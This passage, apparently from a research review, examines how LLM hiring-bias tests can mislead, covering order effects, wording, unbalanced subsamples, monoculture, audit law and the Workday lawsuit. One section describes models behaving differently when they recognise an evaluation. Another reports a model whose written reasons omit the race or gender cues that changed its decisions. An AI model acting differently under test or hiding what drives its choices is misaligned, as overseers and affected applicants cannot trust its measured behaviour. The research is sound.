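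These figures show what would have happened without the swap. Write w₁ for the percentage of choices that went to the woman when she came first, and w₂ for the percentage when she came second. Each order occurred equally often, so the two averages give

w₁ + w₂ = 2 × 56.9 = 113.8

w₁ − w₂ = 2 × 63.5 − 100 = 27.0

The models therefore chose the woman about 70.4% of the time when she was listed first and 43.4% when she was listed second. A test that always listed the man first would have shown a preference for men, and one that always listed the woman first would have shown a preference for women about three times as large as the real one.

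Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. This apparent preference for men disappeared once each label stood for men and women equally often.

The order effect was smaller in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, where the first candidate gained 0.11 positions. This may be because the applications differed in quality, so the models had another basis for ranking them. The order effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest gap between any two demographic groups was 0.049. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so either could be larger.

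### Wording and content

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompt gave only a first name and sometimes a job title or a level of qualification, so the model had to make up the decision. The 820 prompts produced more than two million emails. The gap in overall acceptance rates between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points, and the order of the groups changed with the model and the prompt.

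Mistral 7B gives the clearest example. The table shows the percentage of applicants it accepted.

| Stated qualification | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Highly qualified | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Somewhat qualified | 42.9% | 52.8% |
| Not qualified | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Adding one sentence changed a slight advantage for women into a disadvantage of 9.9 points. A test that described everyone as highly qualified would have shown no gap, because the model accepted nearly everyone described that way.

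But the 820 prompts differ mostly in the facts they give about the job or the candidate's qualifications, since they combine 41 job settings and four qualification settings with only five phrasings. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the way the prompt was written affected all four models tested on hiring decisions in Dutch. By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that a preference for women and minorities persisted across four rewordings.

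Vohra and Ravikiran tested wording more narrowly by rephrasing their hiring instructions in two ways without changing the meaning. At first, both versions seemed to reverse the rating gap.

| Instruction | Black names | White names | Difference in application quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 |
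| First rewording, rebalanced | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, rebalanced | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The apparent penalty came from how the researchers paired names with applications, not from the wording. To save requests, they had tested only some combinations, and the Black names happened to get weaker applications. The last column shows the difference between the two sets of applications under the original instruction, which accounts for the whole apparent penalty. With the names distributed evenly, the penalty disappeared.

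This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a program pairs 12 applications with 40 names by stepping through both lists together, returning to the start of each list when it reaches the end. Both numbers are divisible by 4, so the pairings begin to repeat after 120 of the 480 possible combinations. Each application is paired with only 10 of the 40 names, and if the list of names follows a regular pattern, most of those 10 may come from the same group.

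After the correction, rephrasing changed the gap by at most about 0.02 points. This doesn't contradict the two studies that found models sensitive to their prompts, because Vohra and Ravikiran tried only two rewordings, in one field, on much newer models, and kept all the facts the same.

### Realistic detail

Adding realistic detail about the employer has produced some of the largest changes in results. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) gave models real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little other context, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gaps were about 2 percentage points or less.

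Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

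Other details of the prompt also changed the result. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to reason in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone. The instruction to be selective also moves the cut-off, so the number of candidates near it may explain part of the change.

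The cause of the gaps remains unclear. Meta's description mentioned people "from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted all such phrases.

An employer would not have detected the bias from the models' written reasons alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

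Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal activity. They found the directions in which this activity differed between Black and White names and between men's and women's names, then moved the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along each direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the open models they tested and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also shrank a gap caused by membership of alumni groups at historically Black colleges, although they hadn't used colleges to find the directions. This suggests the models were responding at least partly to race, not only to the colleges' prestige.

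These results limit what we can conclude from the later null result. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no company description, similar to those with which Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps. The newer models may treat people equally in longer and more realistic prompts, but Vohra and Ravikiran's study can't show it. Karvonen and Marks' prompts weren't fully realistic either, since they typically left out a detailed job description.

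### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary use, a test that finds no bias describes only how the model behaves in tests. If an obvious test of bias finds a gap in treatment that disadvantages a minority, the result is harder to dismiss, because training against visible bias should have reduced the gap. A gap that favours a minority is more ambiguous, since a model might overcorrect when a prompt resembles a test of discrimination.

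Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how such prompts affect the pronouns that six open models use for a person with, say, long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, and others did neither. To measure the effect, the researchers added up the changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halved the total. If the shares went from 60%, 20% and 20% to 20%, 20% and 60%, the result would be

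½ × (40 + 0 + 40) = 40%

For most models the average shift was about 50%, usually away from "he" and towards "they". Gao and Kreiss call this a "testing mode" but stress that they mean a pattern of behaviour, not an internal state. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, so a model could respond differently without recognising that it is being tested.

A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values influence their answers, did this in one task by adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. The experiment didn't concern race or gender, and models may have taken the note as a request to be careful. But it shows that telling a model about a test can change the bias measured.

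It is hard to find out whether a model has recognised a test because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, asking may suggest the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran's results show how much the form of the question matters. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. Some questions offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and others let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

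| What the request contained | Five options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application with four hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

When given the five options, the models identified a fairness test in 74% of the requests where all the names came from one group, so there was no racial comparison. Offering that option seems to have prompted many of those answers. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore treat the answers in the models' own words as a minimum and the multiple-choice answers as a maximum, which gives a range of 2% to 70% for the disguised rankings.

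A model's stated answer may also differ from what it represents internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. This doesn't prove that the models used the distinction in their answers, and the classifier may partly have detected differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

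The models in Lukk's study may have split the money equally because they recognised a bias test. Lukk also notes that the prompts may have resembled examples from the models' training, or that the models may simply have treated equal claims equally. Models rarely split the money equally when otherwise similar requests gave different causes of need, which supports the first two explanations, but the cause of need could be a reason to treat people differently. Vohra and Ravikiran made a closer comparison by varying only a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models tied the candidates every time, just as they did when only race varied. The models also described the hobby and neighbourhood requests as bias tests, so this comparison can't separate recognition from equal treatment.

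### What a robust test contains

A robust test uses several wordings and formats, including those the deployed system will use, and reports the result for each. An average over prompts can hide reversals and extremes. Karvonen and Marks reported gaps of up to 12 points after averaging over their four instructions against bias, but individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15 points. Each candidate should also appear equally often in each position.

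The test needs a placebo, a change that carries no information about the groups under study. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (2025) found that edits unrelated to demographics sometimes changed how models ranked résumés as much as demographic changes did. Without a placebo, a researcher could mistake this instability for racial bias. For their placebo, Vohra and Ravikiran sorted names from a single group into pretend groups, so any consistent gap between the pretend groups would be a false alarm. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) repeats identical requests and uses the variation between runs to separate demographic gaps from instability in recruitment screening.

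Researchers can check whether a test detects real gaps by adding a known gap as small as the ones in dispute. They can add it to the models' answers, which checks the analysis, or add a difference to the applications, such as an extra qualification for one group, which also checks whether the models respond to the content of the applications.

Researchers should state the detection limit alongside any null result. With the 1,000 invented pairs in the worked example at the start, the standard error was about 0.8 percentage points, so the limit was about 2.2 points. A finding of "no significant gap" from that test would be only weak evidence against a true gap of 1 point. Lowering the limit to 1 point would take nearly five times as many pairs. To claim that two groups fare equally, researchers also need an equivalence test with a margin chosen before seeing the data.

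Finally, every subsample needs the same balance as the full study. Researchers can check this before comparing groups under a new wording by looking up how the same applications scored under the original one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's unbalanced subsample, those earlier scores averaged 2.96 for applications with Black names and 3.39 for those with White names, so the imbalance was visible before anyone attributed the difference to the new wording.

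## What the measured gaps would mean for real applicants

Paired tests usually report an average difference of a few percentage points or a fraction of a score. The difference affects an applicant only if it moves them across a cut-off. How many people it moves depends on where the employer sets the cut-off and what happens after the model answers, and most paired tests measure neither.

### Where the cut-off falls

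Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants from one group in whole points from 0 to 100, with most scores near 70, and an identity cue lowers every score by one point. If the employer interviews everyone who reaches the cut-off, only applicants who would have scored exactly the cut-off without the cue lose an interview. The table gives invented results for four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Pass without the penalty | Lose their place | Pass with the penalty | Ratio of the two pass rates |
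|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 980 | 5 | 975 | 0.99 |
| 70 | 520 | 40 | 480 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 171 | 24 | 147 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 26 | 5 | 21 | 0.81 |

The penalty keeps 40 people from getting an interview when the cut-off is 70, where most of the scores are, and only five when it is 50 or 90. But at 90, those five are almost a fifth of everyone who would have passed without the penalty. The gap at the strictest employer is tiny in percentage points but the worst of the four as a ratio.

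Real scores cluster more than this. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 mostly gave résumés scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of one point could mean that one applicant in five lost five points and the rest lost none. Many applicants may also share the employer's cutoff score.

Gao and colleagues found race gaps of about 3 percentage points or less in models released since 2024. With a gap of 2 points, the disfavoured group gets one fewer positive answer in every 50 applications, on average. Those losses are spread across many applicants if employers decide independently, but if all employers use the same model, the losses can fall repeatedly on the same people, those whose applications are close to the cut-off.

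### When employers use similar models

Bone and colleagues measured this risk with the ten models they had compared before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for a vacancy, 20 times for each version of the candidate under study. They count a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time:

exclusion rate = candidates whom at least 9 of 10 models usually reject / all candidates

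Both candidates came from the same pool, so a model should reject the one under study about half the time. If ten models made that choice independently, nine or more would reject that candidate in 11 of 1,024 cases, or 1.1%. If they always agreed, the rate would be 50%. The actual rate was 5.6% for the pretrained models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

Post-training made the models' biases more alike, but most of the increase in agreement between their choices came from other factors. The average correlation between two models' demographic biases rose by 0.09, while the correlation between their choices due to other factors rose by 0.38. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the second increase to greater agreement about qualifications, which an employer would want.

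Some of that agreement could still come from bias. The competing candidate also had a name and a graduation year, which stayed the same in every version, so a shared preference for younger people would make the models agree about whom to choose. This effect is probably small, because the race, gender and age of the candidate under study explained only 1.6% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices.

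The versions of each candidate have identical qualifications, so bias explains why the models exclude some groups more often than others. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

The differences among these rates come mostly from age alone, although Bone and colleagues call the rates intersectional because each group combines age, race and gender. In the post-trained models, the age penalty reached 13 percentage points, while no significant interaction between age and either race or gender exceeded about 2 points. Race and gender interacted significantly among younger candidates in five of the ten models. In four of those five, younger Black women did 2 to 4 points worse than the separate effects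 of race and gender would predict when added together, and in the fifth they did 3 points better.

The exclusion rate depends heavily on the format. When the models rated candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, the rates for the eight groups were below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% after it, again differing mainly by age. The profiles were also short, and every imagined employer used the same prompt for the same vacancy. Real applicants apply for different jobs and face different competitors each time.

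### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the outcomes of 4,197,168 real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, had screened the applicants with software that did not use a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

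The study therefore can't show how a language model responds to a name or a dialect, but it shows how averaging can hide a disparity. The same arithmetic applies to any tool that screens for many jobs.

US regulators compare groups by their impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a group faces adverse impact if the ratio of its selection rate to that of the most-selected group is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Such a finding can prompt an investigation. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.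 Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants', respectively. If the software had recommended both groups in these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

In the aggregate, a gap of 5.8 percentage points remained, but the adverse impact disappeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team's summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. A language model whose gender gap reverses between occupations could pass an audit that pools occupations in the same way.

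An impact ratio also measures something different from a paired test. Real applicants differ in skills as well as in race, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the software treated equally able people differently. A tool can also discriminate in a paired test and still pass the four-fifths rule. The employers that Kline and colleagues tested would have passed with a ratio of 0.92, while those in Bertrand and Mullainathan's older experiment would have failed with 0.67.

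Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often the software rejected people for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, roughly 3% of these people would be rejected all four times. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

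They contrast this with Kline and colleagues' data, in which rejections by different employers look independent, and suggest that the excess may be specific to relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few shared reasons to prefer one over another. Real applicants differ in ways that separate employers might also notice. But pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant many times.

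When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. An applicant would still need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### Whether people correct the model

Having a person make the final decision, a safeguard vendors often mention, protects applicants only if that person notices the bias and overrides it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people who chose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI system, and the researchers controlled which racial group, if any, it favoured. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system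 favoured one group, people also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases.

The 90% is a maximum, and people had little reason to disagree with the system because the candidates were equally qualified. An employer's own staff might disagree more often when a recommendation contradicts a résumé. But they would have trouble correcting a gap of 2 percentage points, because it changes about one decision in 50 and each decision can look reasonable by itself. If they follow every recommendation, the whole gap remains in the final decisions.

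Evidence from other settings is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which people following hiring algorithms chose better or less conventional applicants, but they cite a study in which such people discriminated more than people working alone. They also cite a finding that, when there are few applications, people shortlist 18% to 31% of the applicants a system ranks in the bottom half. Positions in the pymetrics data averaged 2,404 applications, and at that volume people are unlikely to reconsider most rejected applicants.

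### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring figures for combinations of attributes. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city have needed an annual independent bias audit. The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection require the auditor to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

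These ratios don't test for an interaction. In the earlier invented example of the additive prediction, a model accepted 60% of White men and 40% of Black women, a ratio of 0.67. If the effects of race and gender were purely additive, it would have accepted 47% of Black women, a ratio of 0.78. Both ratios are below 0.8, so the ratio alone can't show whether the combination matters. But the published summary includes the selection rates, so anyone can calculate the interaction.

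The rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If Black applicants are 3% of the total and half of them are women, the auditor can report results for Black applicants as a whole but leave out both Black women and Black men. The rules do not cover age or disability, although age produced the largest and most consistent penalty in Bone and colleagues' experiment. The law also sets no ratio that a tool must reach.

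Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance does not account for the difference between pooled results and results for each position. Its worked example seems to merge a vendor's data from several employers, the same kind of pooling that made the adverse impact in the pymetrics data disappear.

A state audit in December 2025 found enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

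### The Workday case

The lawsuit against Workday may show how US courts will treat such tools, but no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after companies that used the software rejected him more than 100 times. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, notes that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, which would make it a covert cue.

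The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice's unequal effects. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge kept the California-law claims in the case in June 2026 and refused Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims in July.

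The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists race, sex, age and disability as the grounds, but no combination of them. On November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request and asked the court to break up the age collective. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

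Workday's arguments show why laboratory results are hard to apply to deployed systems. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the age collective. A paired test of GPT-5.4-mini can't show whether these claims are true.

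Records of real outcomes could help but are hard to get. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case does not include it. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court has also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers. An analysis by position and across employers, like the one of pymetrics, would need those records.
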